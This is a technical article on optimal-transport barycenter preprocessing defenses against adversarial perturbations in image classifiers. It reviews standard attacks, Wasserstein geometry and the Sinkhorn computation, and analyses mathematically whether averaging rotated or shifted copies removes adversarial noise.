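# Optimal-transport barycenters as a preprocessing defense for image classifiers

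## Adversarial perturbations, optimal transport and barycenters

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat". An attacker can make the network return a wrong label by changing those values very slightly in the right way. A barycenter defense tries to repair the picture before it reaches the network. It makes a few slightly rotated or shifted copies of the input, computes their average under an optimal-transport cost, and passes that average, called the barycenter, to the network. The averaging is meant to preserve the picture while weakening the attacker's change. *Barycentric Defense* (Subramanyam and Raj, 2022) proposed the method. *Beckman Defense* (Subramanyam, 2023) introduced a version designed to require less computation and applied it to networks that already had some resistance to attack.

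### Perturbations and their budget

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ increases as the network assigns less probability to $y$. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to the image, chosen so that the network misclassifies $x+\delta$.

The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is usually measured by the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that bounding this measure lets each pixel change by up to a fixed limit, here called $\varepsilon$, with no restriction on how many pixels change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness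 range. A common alternative measure is the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, which can stay small when many pixels change a little.

The worst an attacker can do to one image within the budget is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry et al., 2017) bases its account of robustness on the maximum loss that a perturbation within a given budget can cause. If this maximum is small enough, no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so researchers run attacks, each of which gives a lower bound on it. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. This figure is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower, so it can't prove that the network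 is robust.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changing each pixel by 3 percent is enough, starting with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about 96 times the average weight. Random signs would mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift would be less than twice a single weight. The perturbation is therefore strong because its signs line up with those of the weights, pixel by pixel. Networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the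 same effect to appear. Any defense that moves the picture around rests on the assumption that it can disrupt this alignment.

### What the standard attacks look for

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, is the cheapest attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss, and moves each pixel by the full budget in that direction:

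$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)).$$

In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker also seeks the highest loss within the budget, but takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, the attacker moves the image back inside the budget if it has left. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

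Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They minimize $\|\delta\| + c\, f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the network returns the chosen label, and they search for a value of $c$ that balances the two terms. Their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

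*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also seeks a minimal perturbation, by moving the image toward the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's predicted label changes. For a linear two-class classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest step to the boundary is exactly $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the shortest step to the approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 percent to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting perturbations were about a fifth the size of those from FGSM.

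DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack in its basic setting move an image barely over the decision boundary, so almost any further disturbance may push it back. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to move the image as far past the boundary as it can. Good accuracy against DeepFool or basic Carlini-Wagner is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works than good accuracy against PGD.

PGD can also fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third,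 FAB, searches for a minimal perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only queries to the classifier, up to 5,000 per image. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and state expressly that it is not the strongest possible attack.

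### Adversarial training, transfer attacks and adaptive attacks

The defense that has best survived such testing is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each batch of images and then updates the network's weights on the perturbed versions. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defenses from a leading conference. They broke six completely and one partly, but could not refute the claims for adversarial training.

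Those figures are for an attacker who knows the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. This often works, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but it succeeds less often than a direct attack. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 46 percent against direct attacks scored 64 percent against transferred attacks. In the transfer attack of most interest for a preprocessing defense, the attacker computes the perturbation on the base classifier, meaning the network without the preprocessing step, and then submits the perturbed image to the full defense.

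An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is completely specified, using full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues consider attempting such an attack a necessary part of proposing any defense, but the attempt can be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses it examined, although nearly all had come with some adaptive evaluation. It also recommends that attackers include preprocessing functions in the attack wherever possible. This applies to barycenter defenses, which preprocess the image before classification.

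### Images as brightness on a grid

Optimal transport is another way to measure the distance between two images. Dividing every pixel value in a grayscale image by the image's total makes the values sum to 1, so the image can be treated as one unit of brightness spread over a grid. The distance between two such images is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other.

The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport (2018)* explains the calculation with warehouses and factories. Warehouse $i$ holds $a_i$ units of material, factory $j$ needs $b_j$ units, and moving one unit from $i$ to $j$ costs $C_{ij}$. A transport plan $P$ lists the amount $P_{ij}$ to send along each route. The Kantorovich problem is to find the cheapest plan:

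$$\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\qquad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j.$$

The first constraint requires every warehouse to ship exactly what it holds, and the second requires every factory to receive exactly what it needs. For images, the warehouses are the pixels of the first picture and the factories are the pixels of the second.

The cost $C_{ij}$ determines which Wasserstein distance we get. If $C_{ij}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, the minimum is $W_1$, also known as the earth mover's distance. If $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance, the square root of the minimum is $W_2$.

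A row of four pixels shows how $W_1$ and $W_2$ differ. Let the first image be $(½, ½, 0, 0)$ and the second $(0, ½, ½, 0)$, which is the same bar moved one pixel to the right. One plan moves each half one pixel to the right. Another leaves the half on pixel 2 in place and moves the half on pixel 1 to pixel 3. Both satisfy the constraints. Mass times distance sums to ½ + ½ = 1 for the first plan and ½ × 2 = 1 for the second, so $W_1 = 1$ and there is no single best plan. With squared distance, the total is still 1 for the first plan but ½ × 4 = 2 for the second. Squaring penalizes long moves, so the optimal plan under $W_2$ shifts the whole bar by one pixel.

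### From distance to barycenter

An ordinary average of numbers is the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. The barycenter carries this idea over to images. Given images $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ and nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to 1, Werenski, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Measure Estimation in the Barycentric Coding Model*, define the $W_2$ barycenter as

$$\nu^* = \arg\min_{\nu}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k\, W_2^2(\mu_k,\nu).$$

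Putting $W_1$ in place of $W_2^2$ gives a $W_1$ barycenter.

Consider two images, each a row of three pixels, with a bright spot on the left in one, $(1,0,0)$, and on the right in the other, $(0,0,1)$. The pixel mean, which averages the two images pixel by pixel, is $(½, 0, ½)$, an image with two faint spots. To find the barycenter with equal weights, we only need the transport cost for a unit of brightness at each position, because all of it has to travel to pixel 1 for one image and to pixel 3 for the other.

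| Brightness placed at | Average squared distance ($W_2^2$) | Average distance ($W_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 2 | 1 |
| pixel 2 | 1 | 1 |
| pixel 3 | 2 | 1 |

Under $W_2$, the unique barycenter is $(0,1,0)$, a single full-intensity spot at the middle pixel. Its objective value is 1, compared with 2 for the pixel mean. The usual argument for transport averages is that they move features to an intermediate position, whereas a pixel mean leaves faint copies at the original positions.

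In the right-hand column, which uses $W_1$, every position has the same average distance, so every way of spreading the brightness over the three pixels is a barycenter, including the pixel mean. Both barycenter defenses use costs of the $W_1$ type. Subramanyam and Raj base the cost on the number of horizontal and vertical steps the brightness travels, and Subramanyam starts from the earth mover's distance. The single midway spot therefore does not automatically carry over to these defenses. Both papers add terms to the minimization that help determine which of the tied images it produces. A third copy can also break the tie. If its spot is on pixel 2, the average distance falls to ⅔ at pixel 2 and stays at 1 on either side, so the $W_1$ barycenter is a single spot in the middle.

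### The defense and where it came from

The defense first makes transformed copies of the incoming image, which may or may not be perturbed. The two papers call these copies marginals. Subramanyam and Raj use the image itself along with rotations of two or three degrees and a shift of three pixels, while Subramanyam uses rotations of four degrees in either direction. The defense then computes the barycenter of the copies, with an entropy term in the 2022 version and through flows between neighboring pixels in the 2023 version. The classifier's label for the barycenter is the final answer.

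*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) had already tested five input transformations as defenses on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They included JPEG compression and "image quilting", which rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. The simplest of the five, and the most similar to a barycenter defense, cut 30 random crops from each attacked image, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions for them. With this defense, the network classified 40 to 60 percent of attacked images correctly, when the most it could have reached was 76 percent. Guo and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations are sensitive to changes of position and scale. A barycenter defense relies on the same sensitivity but averages images instead of predictions.

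In that experiment the attacker knew the network but did not know about the transformations. In February 2018 Athalye and colleagues built the transformations into the attack, and accuracy under the strongest of the five defenses fell to 0 percent at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered. Such defenses assume that a transformation will wipe out a tiny change. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)* describes this reasoning as flawed in most cases, which is a reason to suspect barycenter defenses too.

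Work on attacks introduced the transport geometry. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) replaced the per-pixel budget with a limit on transport distance. They illustrate the difference with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right produces the maximum per-pixel change but only a small transport distance. Turning every pixel slightly grayer changes each pixel only a little, but the transport distance is large because brightness has to cross half the image. With a budget equal to moving 10 percent of the brightness by one pixel, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7 percent to 3 percent. Adversarial training against the same attack raised that accuracy to 76 percent.

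Subramanyam and Raj cite this work and ask whether the same geometry could be used for defense. Their claim that nobody had yet explored this is too strong. Wong and colleagues had already trained against transport attacks, and *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks (2021)* had added a transport-based loss to adversarial training to align a network's representations of clean and attacked images. Using a barycenter as a preprocessing step was new in 2022. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training (2026)* sets out a separate line of theory showing that adversarial training is equivalent to a generalized barycenter problem. But the distributions in that problem describe whole classes of data rather than the brightness of one image, so the result gives no support to averaging rotated copies.

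The hypothesis behind the 2022 paper is that attacks designed under per-pixel or Euclidean budgets may lose their effect in transport space. The six-pixel example makes this plausible, but whether it holds depends on the kind of perturbation. Suppose an attacker adds 8/255 to one pixel and subtracts it from the next, in a checkerboard over an image of medium brightness. Undoing this requires moving only about 3 percent of the brightness by one pixel, which is well within the budget that Wong and colleagues found highly damaging. Such a fine-grained perturbation is small in both pixel and transport distance, so the choice of distance alone gives no reason to expect a barycenter to remove it. If the defense does remove it, the rotating, shifting and averaging must be responsible.

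## What averaging transformed copies does to the picture and to the noise

Averaging is a standard way to remove noise. If a photographer takes $N$ pictures of one scene, each with independent noise, their average keeps the scene and has only $1/N$ of the noise variance. A barycenter defense makes all its transformed copies from one attacked image, so the perturbation rotates or shifts with the picture. Werenski and colleagues also use barycenters to denoise images, but they fit the noisy image with a barycenter of separate reference images, which do not contain its noise.

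Subramanyam writes that the copies "interfere with the adversarial noise" and that the barycenter's non-linear interpolation suppresses it. The evidence is experimental, and neither defense paper derives the effect. In simple cases, the effect can be calculated exactly, and it depends heavily on the transport cost and on how quickly the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel.

### Shifted copies under the squared-distance cost

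The easiest case uses the $W_2$ cost and copies that differ only by shifts, with nothing leaving the frame. A handwritten digit on a wide black background comes close to this. Let $m_\alpha$ be the center of an image $\alpha$, meaning the average position of its brightness, and let $\alpha^0$ be the same image moved so that its center lies at the origin. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), a textbook, proves that the squared distance splits exactly into two parts:

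$$W_2^2(\alpha,\beta)=|m_\alpha-m_\beta|^2+W_2^2(\alpha^0,\beta^0).$$

In the proof, we write each move in a transport plan as the average move plus a deviation from it. The average move is the difference between the two centers, whichever plan we choose. The deviations average to zero, so the cross term is zero when we square and sum.

The consequence for a defense appears in neither defense paper but takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\mu$ be the attacked image, noise included, with center $m$, and let copy $\mu_k$ be $\mu$ shifted by $v_k$. All the copies have the same centered image $\mu^0$. For any candidate output $\nu$ with center $n$,

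$$\sum_k\lambda_k W_2^2(\mu_k,\nu)=\sum_k\lambda_k|m+v_k-n|^2+W_2^2(\mu^0,\nu^0).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the position of the candidate $\nu$, and the second only on its shape. The first is smallest at $n=m+\sum_k\lambda_k v_k$, and the second is zero exactly when $\nu$ has the same shape as the attacked image. The barycenter is therefore the attacked image shifted by the weighted mean of the $v_k$. With equal weights and opposite shifts, that mean is zero, so the defense returns the attacked image with all its noise.

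This agrees with a more general theorem in *Wide Consensus for Parallelized Inference* (2015). If a family consists of all the distributions made by shifting a single distribution and stretching it along perpendicular axes, then the $W_2$ barycenter of its members is also in the family.

The conclusion about the copies still holds with an entropy term. *The Riemannian geometry of Sinkhorn divergences* (2024) shows that, for squared distance, shifting the images does not change the best entropic plan. The objective therefore splits as before. The output has the same shape as the entropic barycenter of one unshifted copy, so any smoothing comes only from the entropy term.

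Rotations are harder to analyze because the optimal plan between two rotated copies does not, in general, simply turn the brightness back. A linear map can be the optimal transport under squared distance only if its matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and the matrix of a small rotation is not symmetric. If the plan did turn the brightness back, averaging copies rotated by $\theta$ in each direction would move a point at position $x$ to the midpoint of its two rotated positions, $\cos(\theta)\,x$. For rotations of 4 degrees, the output would be the attacked image shrunk by 0.24 percent, with its noise still present. An image made of a few well-separated bright spots behaves this way because each spot is closest to its own counterpart in the other copy, but a densely textured photograph may not.

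### The pixel mean as a filter

The pixel mean behaves quite differently. Suppose $g(x)$ is the brightness along a row of pixels, and we average two copies shifted by $d$ pixels in opposite directions. For a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel and phase $\varphi$, elementary trigonometry gives

$$\tfrac12\big[\cos(2\pi f(x-d)+\varphi)+\cos(2\pi f(x+d)+\varphi)\big]=\cos(2\pi f d)\,\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi).$$

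Averaging leaves the wave in place and multiplies its amplitude by $\cos(2\pi f d)$. Any row of pixels is a sum of such waves, so this factor, called the frequency response, describes the whole effect of averaging on both the picture and the perturbation.

Smooth noise has $f$ close to zero, where the factor is close to 1, so it passes almost unchanged. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 98 percent of its strength when $d=1$. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel contains all frequencies equally. It loses half its variance because each output pixel is the mean of two unrelated values, so its typical size falls by only 29 percent.

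The effect of averaging on noise depends heavily on the noise pattern. The table shows this for a row of gray pixels, each perturbed by +8/255 (written +) or −8/255 (written −), with every pattern repeating along the row. With $d=1$, the noise at each pixel becomes the mean of the noise at its two neighbors.

| Noise before averaging | Noise after averaging |
|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | + + + + + + + + |
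| + + + + − − − − | 0 + + 0 0 − − 0 |
| + + − − + + − − | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| + − + − + − + − | − + − + − + − + |

All four perturbations use the full budget at every pixel. Averaging leaves the constant one unchanged, cancels the one that repeats every four pixels, and reverses the sign of the alternating one without shrinking it.

A reversed perturbation pushes the classifier away from the attacker's goal, so the size of the remaining noise does not fully measure the remaining threat. Suppose the linear unit that Goodfellow and colleagues analyzed has weights of equal size, and their signs at pixels $d$ apart are unrelated. After averaging, a perturbation that was aligned with the weights agrees with them only by chance. The typical shift in the output falls from about 96 times a single weight to less than twice that weight, even though the noise loses only half its variance.

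A single shifted copy would have reduced the attack as much. If neighboring weights tend to share a sign, the aligned perturbation is smooth and keeps most of its effect, which attackers who know about the defense could exploit. The linear unit also exaggerates the benefit of shifting. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, applies the same small filters at every position, so it responds similarly when picture and noise move together. For these networks, the change in the noise's frequencies probably matters more than its change of position.

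Most of the contrast in a photograph varies slowly across the image, so averaging preserves the main shapes but softens edges and fine texture. A filter that keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation is called a low-pass filter. Averaging two shifted copies is only roughly a low-pass filter, because with $d=1$ it reverses the sign of the alternating pattern without weakening it. Adding the unshifted image as a third copy changes the factor to $(1+2\cos(2\pi f d))/3$. With $d=1$, this cuts the alternating pattern to a third of its strength but still reverses its sign.

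### When a transport barycenter is close to the pixel mean

The $W_2$ barycenter of freely shifted copies keeps all the noise, while the pixel mean filters it. For real copies the result is somewhere in between, because the frame of the image stays in place. For example, suppose a flat gray image at half brightness carries the + + − − pattern, and two copies are made by shifting the pattern one pixel each way inside a fixed frame. Moving all the brightness by two pixels would turn the first copy into the second, with an average squared distance of 4 per unit of brightness. Moving only the surplus from the brighter pixels to their darker neighbors shifts about 6 percent of the brightness by one pixel, which lowers the average to 0.06. The optimal plan minimizes this average, so it need not move the noise pattern as a whole, and the argument for free shifts no longer applies.

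A different way of measuring distance makes this precise. Let $u$ be the difference between two images with the same total brightness, treated as continuous densities on the image area. Its $\dot H^{-1}$ norm is

$$\|u\|_{\dot H^{-1}}=\sup\Big\{\int u\,\varphi\,dx\;:\;\int|\nabla\varphi|^2dx\le 1\Big\}.$$

For a wave, this equals the ordinary Euclidean size divided by $2\pi f$. Slow waves count for more, as they should, since evening them out takes brightness further. Peyre (2011), in *Comparison between $W_2$ distance and $\dot{H}^{-1}$ norm*, set out to find when this norm and $W_2$ control each other. Greengard, Hoskins and colleagues (2022), in *On a linearization of quadratic Wasserstein distance*, state the result in the form most useful here. If both densities lie between $a$ and $b$ everywhere on a convex region, with $a>0$, then

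$$b^{-1/2}\|\alpha-\beta\|_{\dot H^{-1}}\le W_2(\alpha,\beta)\le a^{-1/2}\|\alpha-\beta\|_{\dot H^{-1}}.$$

In one dimension, the two distances are equal when one of the images is uniform, as *Localization Coefficients of Functions with Applications in Partial Differential Equations* (2025) proves.

The $\dot H^{-1}$ norm is a Hilbert norm, meaning it comes from an inner product, as Euclidean length does. For any such norm, the weighted mean of a set of points minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to them. So when $a$ and $b$ are close together, their $W_2$ barycenter should be close to their pixel mean.

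Neither defense paper makes this connection, but the two inequalities give an explicit bound. Let $q$ be the pixel mean, $\nu^*$ the barycenter, and $V=\sum_k\lambda_k\|\mu_k-q\|^2_{\dot H^{-1}}$ the spread of the copies around the pixel mean. Then

$$\frac{V+\|\nu^*-q\|^2_{\dot H^{-1}}}{b}\;\le\;\sum_k\lambda_kW_2^2(\mu_k,\nu^*)\;\le\;\sum_k\lambda_kW_2^2(\mu_k,q)\;\le\;\frac{V}{a}.$$

The middle step holds because $\nu^*$ is the minimizer, and the outer steps use the lower and upper bounds on $W_2$. Rearranging gives

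$$\|\nu^*-q\|^2_{\dot H^{-1}}\le\Big(\frac ba-1\Big)V.$$

The first step also needs the density of $\nu^*$ to stay below $b$, which it does with two copies. *Generalized Wasserstein Barycenters* (2024) notes that their barycenter lies on McCann's interpolation, the path of images we get by moving brightness in straight lines along an optimal plan. Peyre uses the fact that the density along this path never exceeds the larger of the maximum densities at its two ends.

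For gray at half brightness with noise of plus or minus 8/255, the ratio of the largest to the smallest pixel value, $b/a$, is 1.13. In the worst case, the barycenter is 0.37 times as far from the pixel mean as the copies typically are. Halving the noise lowers this limit to 0.25, and the limit approaches zero as the contrast falls.

The bound requires the copies to fill the same region, have the same total brightness, contain no black areas and have low contrast. The contrast condition applies to the picture as well as the noise, but a local version of the result relaxes it somewhat. Greengard and colleagues show that for a smooth picture that is bright everywhere, $W_2$ between it and a slightly changed version equals a brightness-weighted form of the norm, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the change. The picture itself can then vary, as long as the copies differ little from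 one another.

These conditions fail everywhere in images of handwritten digits on black, and in photographs they fail at sharp edges, where the rotated copies differ a lot. In a real image, a $W_2$ barycenter would therefore filter noise in evenly lit areas roughly as the pixel mean does, but would tend to carry noise along with bright objects on dark backgrounds.

### Ties under the plain-distance cost

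Both defenses, however, use costs of the $W_1$ type, and *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) points out that the optimal shift between two images need not equal the difference of their centers for powers other than two. Under $W_1$, the ties seen earlier with two bright spots arise for any pair of copies. With two copies of equal weight and equal total brightness, the triangle inequality gives, for every candidate $\nu$,

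$$W_1(\mu_1,\nu)+W_1(\mu_2,\nu)\ge W_1(\mu_1,\mu_2).$$

A mixture $(1-t)\mu_1+t\mu_2$ lies at distance $t\,W_1(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ from the first copy and $(1-t)\,W_1(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ from the second. These distances add up to $W_1(\mu_1,\mu_2)$, the smallest possible total, so either copy, the pixel mean and every other mixture of the two are all barycenters. *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) gives this as a basic example. It uses the name "medians" for the minimizers because the median of a set of numbers minimizes the sum of distances to them, while the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances.

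Other images tie with the mixtures for the minimum. The image halfway along an optimal transport plan is a minimizer for $W_1$, as it is for higher powers, according to *Approximation of Wasserstein distance with Transshipment* (2019). A second example from Carlier and colleagues shows that for opposite shifts with nothing cropped, another minimizer is the unshifted image, which in a defense is the attacked image.

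The + + − − noise pattern produces such a tie. Shifting it one pixel each way inside a fixed frame gives the copies − + + − and + − − +. In one dimension, $W_1$ is the sum over pixels of the absolute differences between the two images' running totals, a formula from *Computational Optimal Transport*. In units of 8/255, the noise in the first copy has running totals −1, 0, 1, 0, and the noise in the second has 1, 0, −1, 0, so the copies are 4 units apart. The flat gray row has running totals of zero and lies 2 units from each copy, so its distances to the two copies also add up to 4. Transport cost therefore does not favor the noise-free row over either noisy copy.

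The solver's starting point and any terms added to the objective determine which of the tied images it returns. Subramanyam and Raj add the term $\tfrac12\theta\|x-p\|^2$, where $p$ is the output, $x$ is the incoming image and $\theta$ is a constant set to 100,000. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, analyze this technique for medians in general. Adding the squared distance to a chosen point makes the objective strongly convex, so it has a single minimizer, and a larger weight pulls that minimizer toward the chosen point.

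In the 2022 defense, the anchor is the attacked image. For two opposite shifts with nothing cropped, the attacked image already minimizes the transport part, and the added term is zero there. Without the entropy term, the attacked image is therefore the unique solution for any positive $\theta$. This result does not hold exactly for rotated and cropped copies, but the solution is still pulled toward the attacked image. The paper's sensitivity test is consistent with this, since the barycenter blurred when $\theta$ was lowered and image quality remained reasonable when it was raised.

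The 2022 defense includes the incoming image among its copies, which also helps preserve the noise. Carlier and colleagues show that if identical images hold more than half the total weight, the $W_1$ barycenter equals that image, whatever the others look like. They value this as robustness, since drastically distorting a median of equally weighted images requires changing at least half of them. But every copy in the defense carries the attacker's change, so the same robustness preserves the noise. In the larger of the 2022 paper's two sets, five of the six copies almost coincide near the middle of the image.

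Subramanyam doesn't include the incoming image among the copies or add a term that pulls the output toward it. The objective penalizes the output's total brightness, but when the copies have equal total brightness, this penalty is the same for every mixture. Only the other added terms and the starting point can then determine which mixture is chosen.

### Choosing the rotations and shifts

If misalignment is what weakens the noise, the main design choice is how much misalignment to introduce. A rotation misaligns the image much more near the corners than near the center, because rotating by $\theta$ radians moves a point at distance $r$ from the center by about $r\theta$. On a 32-by-32 image, a 4-degree rotation moves a corner by about 1.5 pixels but a point five pixels from the center by only 0.35.

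The table applies the factor $\cos(2\pi f d)$ to the pixel mean of copies rotated 4 degrees either way, as in the 2023 paper. This treats the rotation as a local shift and ignores interpolation. The stripes run at right angles to the local motion, the orientation in which the rotation misaligns them most.

| Distance from center | Movement of each copy | Stripes repeating every 4 pixels | Every 8 pixels | Every 16 pixels |
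|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 0.35 pixels | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 pixels | 0.70 pixels | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 15.5 pixels (middle of an edge) | 1.08 pixels | −0.13 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 21.9 pixels (corner) | 1.53 pixels | −0.74 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Averaging rotated copies filters the image most strongly near the border, but the object in a CIFAR-10 photograph usually sits near the middle. Five pixels from the center, even fairly fine stripes retain 85 percent of their strength. Moving a point there by a full pixel would require rotating the image by 11.5 degrees, which would move the corners by 4.4 pixels. Concentric rings of noise survive everywhere, because rotation leaves them unchanged.

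Larger angles damage the picture, however. Subramanyam and Raj tried them and found that too much rotation itself lowers the classifier's accuracy, so they stopped at 3 degrees. Even adding two copies, rotated by 3 degrees each way, to the existing four lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.5 percent to 88.4 percent.

A shift moves every pixel by the same amount. Subramanyam and Raj chose a three-pixel shift because shifts are common in data augmentation, the practice of training on altered images. But only one of their copies is shifted. If the other five coincide near the center, a pixel mean leaves independent noise with $(5/6)^2+(1/6)^2$, or 72 percent, of its variance. With four copies, 62.5 percent remains. The transport cost may further weaken the shifted copy's influence, for the reason Carlier and colleagues give.

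Rotation also blurs the image before any averaging. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so its value has to be estimated. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, uses a weighted mean of the four nearest pixels. For an offset $s$ between two pixels, independent noise keeps $(1-s)^2+s^2$ of its variance in that direction, which is all of it at $s=0$ and half at $s=½$. Across a 32-by-32 image rotated by 4 degrees, interpolating in both directions leaves a little under half the variance on average. A single rotated copy can therefore remove about as much independent noise as averaging two copies shifted by whole pixels. The effect is weaker near the center, where the offsets are small.

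Rotating or shifting a copy also leaves gaps at the edges of the frame. On a 32-by-32 image, a 4-degree rotation leaves four thin wedges, up to about one pixel deep, that cover about 3 percent of the area. A three-pixel shift uncovers about 9 percent. Subramanyam reports black portions at the border of the barycenters and attributes them to the interpolation of rotated images. If the software fills the gaps with black, the copies also lose some of their total brightness, so the exact ties under $W_1$ hold only approximately. Such borders don't appear in the complete photographs a classifier is trained on, which may account for part of the accuracy lost on clean images.

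Low-pass filtering can also explain Subramanyam's demonstration of noise suppression. The demonstration uses three images of a Gaussian blob, a bright spot that fades smoothly in all directions. One image is clean, one has random noise and one has adversarial noise. The barycenter of the clean image looks much like the original, and the other two barycenters are visibly less noisy than their inputs. Any mild blur would do the same, because a smooth blob has almost no fine detail to lose. If the blob is round and centered, rotating the image changes only the noise.

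Testing whether optimal transport adds anything would require running the same classifier on the barycenter, the pixel mean of the same copies, a single rotated copy and a plain blur of similar strength. Neither defense paper reports this comparison.

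## Computing the entropic barycenter

Subramanyam and Raj compute their barycenter with a method from Cuturi and Peyré's *A Smoothed Dual Approach for Variational Wasserstein Problems* (2015). The method smooths the transport cost by adding an entropy term, then solves the equivalent dual problem, which has closed-form gradients.

### Adding entropy to the transport cost

A transport problem can have several cheapest plans, and finding even one is slow for large images. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed a smoothed version:

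$$W_\gamma(p,q)=\min_{P\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where the rows of the plan $P$ must still sum to $p$ and its columns to $q$. The second term is lowest when the plan spreads brightness over many routes, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The solution is unique and has the form $P_{ij}=a_iK_{ij}b_j$, where $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\gamma}$ is called the kernel. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors $a$ and $b$ by rescaling the rows to sum to $p$, then the columns to sum to $q$, and repeating until both conditions hold.

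In the earlier example of a bar moving one pixel to the right, where two plans tied under $W_1$, the entropic solution sends a quarter of the brightness along each of four routes: from pixel 1 to pixels 2 and 3, and from pixel 2 to pixels 2 and 3. In general, as Cuturi and Peyré prove, the solution approaches the optimal plan with the highest entropy among all optimal plans as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

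The entropy term used above also blurs the barycenter. Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020), in *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, trace this blur to the term's reference measure. *Doubly Regularized Entropic Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) shows that some forms of the term blur the barycenter while another tends to shrink it.

### The objective and its dual

Let $x$ be the incoming image, attacked or clean, and $q_1,\dots,q_N$ its transformed copies. Subramanyam and Raj give all copies equal weight and look for the image $p$ that minimizes

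$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N W_\gamma(p,q_k)+\frac\theta2\|p-x\|^2.$$

Subramanyam and Raj added the second term for stability. They write that the computation can be unstable with penalties on $p$ alone, such as $\|p\|^2$, which Cuturi and Peyré had suggested. Keeping $p$ close to $x$ is meant to stop it from diverging as the iterations continue.

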